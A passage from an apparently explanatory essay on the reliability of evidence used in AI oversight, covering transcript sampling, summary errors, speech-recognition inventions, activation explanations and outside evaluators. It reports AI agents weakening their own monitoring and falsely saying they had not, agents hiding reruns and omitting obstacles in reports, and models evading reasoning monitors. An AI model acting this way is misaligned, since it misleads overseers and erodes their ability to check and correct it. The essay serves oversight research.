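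Targeted reading would never find the two faults outside the risky group, and it could do worse than random reading if the overseer guesses wrongly which actions are risky. It also cannot show how common a fault is overall, because the overseer chose those transcripts for being unusual. An overseer needs a random sample to estimate how common faults are and to find unexpected ones, and a separate targeted sample to check for known dangers. A scanner can help choose the targeted sample, even with the error rates described earlier, provided that the random sample also includes transcripts the scanner passed.

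### Cost, privacy and tired readers

Text records take little space to store, and most of the work is in reading them. The research run that Pilditch and colleagues examined would take one person months to read, but its text fills only about 50 megabytes, less than many phone videos. Critics object that keeping everything is expensive, and this objection is stronger for screen recordings and body-camera footage, which take much more space.

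Reading time varies just as widely. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read 299 transcripts of 10,000 words each. If every transcript were as long as the research run, the same sample would take nearly a century of working time. For such runs, people can read only extracts, which a model or a sampling rule has to choose. Supporters of keeping the original can accept this, because a reviewer who doubts an extract can still read the pages around it.

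Brinsa warns that if courts rely on a file's history, whoever holds that history gains an advantage. A large company can archive every file automatically with its codes and timestamps. A tenant who received a video through a messaging app may have only a compressed copy, and under Capra's proposed list the missing original would count against the video even if it is genuine.

This view is hard to reconcile with privacy because a complete transcript may contain medical questions, passwords or the names of people who never used the system. Anthropic built Clio partly so that staff would not have to read such conversations. The EU's six-month minimum retention period does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise, so an organization may have to delete text that an investigator later wants.

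Engineers can reduce the conflict. A company can encrypt the original, give reviewers a copy without names, and log everyone who opens the full version. It can also build the chain from the code of each entry instead of its text, so that deleting the text does not break the chain. The remaining code can show whether a copy that turns up elsewhere is genuine, but it cannot restore the deleted text.

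Another weakness is that the figure of 299 assumes readers notice every fault. If a reader notices the fault in only half of the transcripts that contain it, a 1% fault behaves like a 0.5% fault, and the overseer needs 598 transcripts. Having two people read each transcript raises the chance of noticing a fault to 75%, if they miss faults independently. The overseer then needs only 398 transcripts, but that means 796 readings, so having one person read each of 598 is more efficient. Some double reading is still worthwhile, because disagreements between readers show how much they miss. A larger sample doesn't help if none of the readers would recognize the fault.

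### Transcripts without reasoning

The value of an original record also depends on what the system writes down. Many current models produce reasoning text before they act, and that text is often the best evidence of why an agent did something. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

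Suppose an agent deletes a file that was causing a test to fail. If the transcript contains a passage about deleting the file to make the test pass, the overseer has evidence of cheating. But if it records only the deletion, the overseer can't tell whether the agent took a deliberate shortcut or was clumsily trying to tidy up. Preserving the log perfectly would not help, because the reasoning was never in it.

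People who investigate human conduct face the same difficulty, and they infer intentions from actions, often across many occasions. An overseer could do the same by checking whether the agent deletes files only when they cause tests to fail. This requires a complete record of the agent's actions. A developer could also store some of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working, but the tools needed to interpret them are still being developed.

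An earlier report, the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews and found that current oversight methods will likely weaken and that emerging ones are not yet mature enough to make up for this. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring models' actions would be enough to prevent harm, and about whether models that reason entirely in their internal states will replace those that reason in text.

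## How far summaries, transcripts and self-reports depart from what happened

Supporters of model-assisted review and supporters of strict record-keeping disagree partly because they expect different error rates in models' accounts. Researchers have measured some of these rates.

Suppose a transcript records that a coding agent ran 20 tests, passed 18 and disabled the two that failed. A report saying that all 20 passed is false, because two of the passes are invented. A report saying only that 18 passed is true but omits the disabled tests. A report that describes the 18 passes for a page and mentions the disabled tests in half a line omits nothing, but its emphasis is misleading. Invention and omission correspond to the false vessels and missing lesions in MRI. Misleading emphasis has no close counterpart in MRI, and it is the hardest of the three to score because every sentence may be true.

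### Summaries that broaden a finding

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024, and the team tested six newer ones in March 2025.

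They looked for summaries that stated a broader conclusion than the original text. A model could do this by dropping a quantity such as "75%", changing a result from the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into advice. For example, a summary might recommend a therapy when the text reported only that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from it.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number of such summaries rose to 80. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

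Summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B contained broad conclusions far more often than the abstracts did, while those by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the abstracts. All ten models are now well over a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Some of the changes are also mild, such as a shift of tense that may mislead nobody, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified.

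The same habit could matter more in a safety report. If an agent stayed within its permissions in 48 of 50 runs, summarizing this as "the agent stays within its permissions" hides the two runs an overseer most wants to read. Anthropic's staff checked whether summaries were accurate enough to judge harm, but a summary can meet that standard and still overstate how general a result is.

Agents also condense their own history while they work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the software replaces earlier material with a summary, a step called compaction. In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that each compaction can leave out details such as why a fix failed. The company has added a way for the model to keep notes instead of repeatedly compressing the same material.

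Compaction can introduce errors into an agent's report even when the agent conceals nothing. Suppose an agent's attempted repair breaks a login page, and the next compaction drops that fact. The agent's final report may then omit the broken page because the agent no longer has a record of it. A reviewer can still find the problem if the company stored the session as it was before compaction.

### Words for a silent recording

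If nobody speaks in a recording, the correct transcript is blank. Any sentence that speech-recognition software writes for it comes entirely from the software's prior.

The best-known measurements concern Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection that includes many people with aphasia, a language disorder. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied a false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) adds that Koenecke and colleagues found higher rates in recordings with long pauses. People who struggle to find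 words pause often, so Whisper may be especially likely to invent text when it transcribes their speech.

An error rate of 1% per clip adds up over a conversation. If an interview consists of 30 such clips and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one invention is

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

The evaluation *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in Whisper's transcripts of four of 16 whole conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added a line about a wife "whom I loved so much". At the end of another, it added a subtitle credit. A reader would probably notice the credit, but the line about the wife suits the mood of the conversation. The evaluation advises users to recheck the audio when in doubt, but they may have no reason to doubt a sentence that fits.

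Later researchers gave Whisper recordings that contained no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) varied the type and length of the sounds, and collected the text Whisper most often invented into a list that software can use to remove it. Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of the inputs in that study. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.88% for the same model on different non-speech recordings, and cut this to 27.33% by adjusting its internal activations. The gap between 40% and 87% suggests that the rate depends heavily on the choice of test sounds.

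Newer systems have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several of them on files of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files and FunASR for 29.3%, while a system designed to recognise uncertain signals did so for 4.5%. These figures don't measure how often the software invents text in ordinary conversation, where most of the audio contains speech.

Listening to the recording would expose the error, but a second transcript may not, because developers train some other speech models on Whisper's output. If a product deletes the audio after transcribing it, the reader can't check the transcript against the recording, just as a hospital that has discarded its raw scanner data can't check an image against that data.

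Police forces now use similar software to draft reports from body-camera footage. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes a draft report from Heber City in December 2025 that stated the officer had become a frog. The camera had recorded dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing at the scene, and the software treated the dialogue as an account of real events.

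The police caught this error because it was absurd. If the film had been a crime drama, the draft might have attributed an actor's confession to someone in the room. The footage would still show that the words came from the film, and the first draft, if kept, would show that the software had introduced the error.

### Agents' reports on their own work

An agent's final report can mislead without inventing anything. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, saw this when it asked agents to discover a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the agents' methods with a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen that method.

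Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for training time, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models then reran nearly identical training jobs, which made a good score by chance more likely.

Reporting only the best of several runs can make an ineffective method look effective. Suppose a method has no effect, and its score varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The average gain over many runs is zero, but the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the baseline on average. An agent that reports only that run gives a real score but misleads the reader by leaving out the other nine.

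Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing, and only for some of the measures. Yet both models noted in their transcripts that reruns would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

The write-ups also barely acknowledged earlier work, and they described their own methods at length even though those methods did little. Newer models behaved similarly. GPT-6 Astra built on a partial copy of the human method without naming it. Its training data probably included that method, and the agent had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation.

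Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so an overseer who fact-checked each sentence would have found little wrong. The researchers discovered the problems by reading the transcripts and checking the results. This was one research task with a few models, so it cannot show how often agents write misleading reports.

In November 2026, OpenAI measured a narrower fault in two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported their work, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the models' safety documentation. An obstacle might be a missing file that kept the agent from finishing a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". The models did about as well as their predecessor on most other alignment tests, so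 a model can do well overall and still report its work less completely.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. With the summaries of medical abstracts, by contrast, a general request to avoid inaccuracies seemed to make the summaries worse. A specific request to report obstacles may work better because it specifies which facts to include. The two results come from different models and tasks, though, and an instruction about obstacles may not help with facts that nobody thought to request.

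### What written reasoning leaves out

In the Epoch AI test, the models' working text was more candid than their final reports, but an overseer who reads a model's reasoning may still not learn why it acted. Developers train models to produce useful text before an answer, and that text need not describe the process that produced the answer.

The most recent evidence is another finding that Mowshowitz lists from the November 2026 system card. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. These monitors can still catch some sabotage, but reasoning that looks harmless is now weaker evidence that the model acted harmlessly.

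Researchers can test whether a model's text omits a cause of its answer by changing one part of the prompt. If the answer changes and the text never mentions that part, the text has left out a cause. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on Claude Opus 4.6 by asking it for a random odd number. Without further instructions, the model always gave one. When a hidden system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The comparison clearly identifies the cause, but the effect varied with the size of the reward and did not appear with the public version of the model.

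The same team describes the opposite problem, in which the reasoning is right but the final answer contradicts it. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out repeatedly that the answer to a problem was 24 and then wrote 48. A reader who saw only the calculation would have expected the model to answer 24.

In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number. Its answer was correct, but a user who had asked for the tool's result would have had no warning that the tool was broken. The transcript contains both numbers, so a reviewer could find the conflict. It does not show why the model ignored the tool, so the team examined the model's internal activations.

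### Turning activations into prose

An overseer can store a model's activations, which are long lists of numbers, but cannot read them. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, turns one such list into a few short passages of English. Of the accounts in this section, these passages are the most like a reconstructed image, because a network converts numbers that people cannot interpret into something that looks familiar, and no readable original exists for comparison.

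The system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor, g, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both parts to make the average of

‖h − g(z)‖²

as small as possible. This resembles a data-consistency check, with the reconstructor as the forward operator. In MRI, however, physics supplies that operator, whereas the reconstructor is a network that learns alongside the verbalizer, so the two can adapt to each other's mistakes.

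Suppose a model had only two internal states, one for text about cats and one for text about dogs. If the verbalizer wrote "dogs" for the cat state and "cats" for the dog state, the reconstructor could learn to undo the swap and recover every activation exactly. The reconstruction score would be perfect even though every description was false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does.

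Anthropic's team took steps against such private codes. Before the main training, they taught the verbalizer to imitate another Claude model's summaries of the text so far, and later penalized it for drifting from that style. They also paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor still recovered the activations nearly as well from these altered versions, so it mostly used the ordinary meaning of the words.

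The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if its reconstruction is exact. The Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.75, the reconstruction misses a quarter of the variance, and readers cannot tell from the score whether the missing part matters.

### How much of the prose is false

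Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call false content in the descriptions confabulation. They can check claims about the text the model was reading because they have that text, and they found false claims at a substantial rate. The descriptions were right about broad themes more often than about details. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records might identify the subject correctly but falsely claim that the text named a particular source.

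Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They used another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to split each description into claims and compare them with the source text. They also retrained NLAs on three models and built an alternative called Flow-NLA. The table gives the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

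| Model under study | Anthropic's release | Retrained version | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | — | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | — | — |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | — | — |

These descriptions were still useful. A separate judge that saw only the description correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the source text. It also picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

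One example shows how both can be true. The source text gave a singer's stage name and his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". An image reconstruction network makes a similar error when it draws a realistic vessel where the patient has none.

An invented name may help the reconstructor, because any person's name indicates that the activation concerns names. Anthropic's deletion tests fit this explanation. Removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the subject harmed it more than removing unrelated false claims.

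The percentages may overstate the problem, because a description can refer to what the model is about to write. The source text does not yet contain this, so the judge could mark a correct claim as unsupported. Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved during training, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose. Their strongest correlations, from 0.78 to 0.96, are for an index that combines false claims with poor writing, not for false claims alone.

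Lek and colleagues also found that the training score can fail to reward an informative description. Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1 that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description establishes that it is horizontal. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the arrow points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 for the four directions, which also average 2, so the description earns no reward even though it rules out half the possibilities.

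Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If the noisy arrow points between right and up, and the description says the true arrow is horizontal, the reconstructor can work out that it points right, so the description now improves the score. This method reduced false claims in all three models and kept most of the gain in usefulness, but at least 60% of the claims still lacked support. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also starts from the observation that such descriptions can be incomplete or wrong, but proposes a different remedy.

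### Checking a description of a hidden state

Comparing a description with the source text can expose a false name, but it cannot test the claims that matter most to a safety team, such as that the model suspects it is being tested, because they concern something the text never states. Anthropic's team therefore looks for themes that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words, since recurring claims were more often true, and then looks for evidence from other sources.

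One check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

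In the rigged calculator case, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate technique, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported this account.

The most convincing check on the descriptions came from the training data, a record outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. Those references led the team to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

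Claims about unspoken suspicion have no such record. To test them, the team took descriptions at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate, and artificially strengthening the model's internal signal for "this is a test" raised it.

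These results show that the measure responds to something connected with testing. Šekrst and Geld object that it might be responding to the prompts' artificial style or a benchmark's format instead of a belief about being tested. The flagging rule also makes the absolute rates hard to interpret. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, checking 50 descriptions per response would flag about 5% of responses from these mistakes alone. Anthropic's team recommends using the measure only to compare conditions. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measure detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in its own text.

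The method is also too slow for routine monitoring. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens. An overseer would need another model to summarize the descriptions, and the summary could omit or distort their contents.

### What rereading the source can catch

An overseer who doubts an account can return to the record behind it. How well this works depends on the fault.

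| Account | Main fault | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary that broadens a medical finding | Emphasis | The matching passage in the article |
| Sentence that nobody spoke | Invention | That moment of the recording, if it survives |
| Officer who became a frog | Invention | The footage |
| Research write-up without the reruns | Omission | The full transcript and the training logs |
| Answer that ignores a tool's result | Omission | The tool's output in the transcript |
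| Answer that a hidden reward influenced | Omission | A second run without the reward |
| False name in a description of an activation | Invention | The text that the model was reading |
| Unspoken suspicion of a test | Unknown | No direct check; only experiments and other indirect evidence |

Inventions are easier to catch than omissions, just as false lesions are easier to catch than missing ones. Catching a fault of emphasis also requires judgement, and two careful readers may disagree about whether half a line was enough. If the record never contained the cause of an action, as with the hidden reward's influence on the model, rereading it cannot help, and the overseer has to run an experiment.

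None of the studies above measures how often a current model's summary of a long agent transcript omits an event that would have changed the overseer's decision. A benchmark for this could start with several hundred transcripts that people have read in full, each containing at least one serious event, such as a disabled test or an unauthorized change to permissions. It would also include transcripts without such events, to check for false alarms. The benchmark would test current models' summaries of all these transcripts, along with the agents' own final reports.

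One group of overseers would then decide whether to investigate from the summary or report, and another from the full transcript. This is like testing whether radiologists reach the same diagnosis from a fast scan as from a slow one. Scoring the decisions also accounts for emphasis, because a fact mentioned in half a line counts as lost if readers overlook it. If the summaries led to the right decision for all of 300 serious events, the developers could be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar events was below about 1%.

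## Whether the model that prepares the evidence is independent of what is being judged

An MRI network may draw a vessel that the patient does not have, but it has no stake in the diagnosis. The company that sells it and the employees who co-author studies of it do have a stake, but the network has no information about which finding would suit them. In AI oversight, a model may summarize its own transcript, grade its successor or look for faults in a closely related model, so its errors can depend on what the evidence would reveal.

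Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks, and 95 of its 100 reports are correct. If the errors fall at random, it reports about 86 successes. If all five errors are failures reported as successes, it reports 95 successes and only five of the ten failures. The reports are equally accurate in both cases, so an overseer who knows only their accuracy cannot tell how many failures went unreported.

A model that prepares evidence can lack independence in three ways. It may be working on its own evaluation (self-involvement), it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks or as another reader (shared error), or its training or task may favour one account of events over another (interest). Training that rewards flattering reports is enough to create an interest in this sense, even if the model has no feelings or plan.

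### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes the best-known thought experiment on this problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the owner can see the diamond only through cameras. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. A planner then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to the owner. The system can produce such a video by keeping the diamond safe, or by letting a thief take it and putting a convincing picture of it in front of the camera.

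In imaging terms, the real vault and the faked one differ only in the cameras' null space, where the cameras cannot record the difference. A patient's anatomy does not depend on what the scanner can miss, but the planner chooses plans by the video alone. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, of which eight keep the diamond safe, two fake the video and 990 visibly fail. Only one plan in 500 is a fake, but the planner cannot distinguish between the ten with a good video, so it has a one in five chance of picking a fake. If a cleverer thief leaves only one plan that really works, the chance rises to two in three. More cameras would expose some fakes, but a more capable planner might find others.

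The main reply is to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. To predict the faked video correctly, the system probably has to represent somewhere that the diamond is gone. Developers could add a "reporter", a network that reads this internal state and answers questions about the vault, and train it on cases where people know the answer.

Christiano and colleagues object that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the system knows into an answer. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If people labelled every training case correctly, both reporters would get them all right. They disagree only when the video misleads people, and people cannot supply correct labels for those cases. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about chatbots, which can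 earn the same reward for telling the truth as for telling questioners what they believe.

The training data don't determine which reporter is learned, just as a sum of 10 doesn't determine the values of two pixels, so something like a prior has to settle it. Developers could favour simpler reporters, hoping that simulating a person takes more work than reading off a fact. But if the system's concepts are very unlike human ones, translating them could be harder than simulating a person.

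It is less clear how much this should worry an overseer today. The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so a counterexample only has to be possible. EleutherAI, a research group that later worked on the problem, accepts in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that asking a model what it thinks can be reasonable in some contexts. Anthropic's descriptions of activations resemble a reporter's answers, but their main training score rewards recovering the activation instead of convincing a person. That removes one reason for the descriptions to match what people believe, though they still contain many false details.

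### A model that helped to debug its own tests

Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company disclosed this in the 2026 system card, the document that reports its tests of the model, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it.

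Anthropic judged the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it considered dangerous, coherent misaligned goals unlikely in models trained by its current methods, and because it had found no evidence of them in this model. The second reason is partly circular if it relies on tests that the model had helped to repair, but only partly, because Anthropic also used outside testers, observations from pilot deployments and tools that examine the model's internal workings.

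A model can distort its own evaluation without any such goal. Suppose a test crashes in 30 of 100 runs, and the model passes 63 of the other 70, or 90%. If the model repairs the test software and its fix mistakenly counts crashes as passes, the score becomes 93%. That score looks normal, so nobody has a reason to inspect the fix. Anthropic warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

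The company later used Opus 4.6 in testing its successor, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page in an online digest of the successor's system card, the older model served as a judge of mathematical proofs, a grader and a transcript reviewer. Using an older model avoids direct self-evaluation, but both models come from the same developer and may share blind spots.

A model's involvement in the work it presents for review can also build up slowly in a company's code. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic AI developer. An agent submits its code with an explanation of what it did and why. Reviewers read the explanation and tend to accept the stated purpose,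 which makes their review less independent.

The agent's code, tests and documentation then become the standard for judging later work. Suppose an agent habitually ignores time zones. It writes a booking program that gives the wrong times and a test that expects them, so the program passes. The next agent copies the pattern because the existing code looks normal. The team worked from public descriptions of how companies operate, so it identified ways independence could erode but did not measure how often this happens.

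### Two readers with the same blind spots

An obvious safeguard is to have a second model read every transcript. Suppose each reader misses 20% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

or 4%. If they fail on the same transcripts, both miss 20%, and the second reader adds nothing. In between, with a correlation ρ between the misses and the same miss rate m for each reader, the share is

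m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, so the second reader cuts the misses from 20% to 12%.

Agreement between two scanners is also less reassuring when their errors are correlated. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 transcripts were bad, and a scanner flagged 80 of those and passed 98% of the rest. About one in 486 of the transcripts it passed was bad. If a second scanner with the same error rates but independent errors also passes a transcript, the chance that it is bad falls to about one in 2,400. If the second scanner makes exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at about one in 486.

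Adding more readers does not help catch the bad transcripts that all of them would miss. If no available model can detect 10 of the 100 bad transcripts, the company will miss at least those 10, whether it pays for two readers or 20.

Goel and colleagues examined the problem in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

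CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would give the same answer if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose both answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical answers. The full measure uses the probability each model gives every option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

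The study found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. The preference remained after the study controlled for accuracy, in case the similar models were simply better. This extends an earlier finding that models favour their own output. A company that avoids self-grading by choosing a closely related model as the judge may therefore keep some of the same bias.

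Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. If this trend has continued, model readers are becoming less independent just as overseers rely on them more. But the study is from February 2025, so the models it tested are now old. It also measured agreement on benchmark questions, and two models that make the same mistakes in chemistry won't necessarily overlook the same misconduct in a transcript.

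### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents in which its agents weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One then falsely told the user that it had left the monitoring in place.

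Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe. It thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish its task. OpenAI also said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" and would investigate further.

The false denial does not establish whether the agent meant to deceive. It may have been hiding what it did, but it may also have lost track of its earlier steps, or its training may have favoured reports of a job done cleanly. The agent is on record as having considered the safeguards, which makes simple ignorance less likely, but an agent can lose such details when software condenses its history. The motive behind the misleading research write-ups in Epoch AI's test was similarly unclear.

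Researchers could test whether an agent's false reports come from confusion or self-interest by collecting 100 runs in which it left the monitoring alone and 100 in which it weakened the monitoring, then asking it for a report on each run. If 12 reports are false in one group and 11 in the other, the agent is probably confused. If 23 are false in the runs where it weakened the monitoring and none in the others, its errors favour the more flattering account. Even that pattern would not show whether the agent had planned to deceive anyone. OpenAI says it is developing evaluations of whether models tend to evade monitoring.

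Imaging has no close counterpart to these incidents, because a reconstruction network may process measurements badly but does not interfere with the scanner. An agent with access to the monitoring software can affect both the account an overseer reads and the record the overseer would use to check it. The evaluator METR argued the same month that companies should treat observability tools, which show what AI systems are doing, as security-critical infrastructure.

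### Outside evaluators and redacted evidence

Companies also prepare evidence about themselves. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up the company's research but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

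METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are consistent with 1.97, so the fault is one of emphasis, but someone who read only the public version could not have found it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

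METR published this review alongside a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

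METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for that estimate, so the public cannot see it. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's choice among them as well as its description of what it saw.

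METR could say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. When a network smooths away the grain in a scan, the person reading the scan gets no such warning.

In another engagement, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it examined Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from.

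| METR's work in 2026 | What METR examined | Anthropic's control over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests of its own | Could review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment risks, October | One internal report | Could veto or redact | No redactions; minor wording and method changes |
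| Research speed-up, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

The October review's writers saw far less than the November team, although their review contains no redactions and so looks the most open. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence. An outsider also needs to know what the evaluator was allowed to examine.

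SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and says that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

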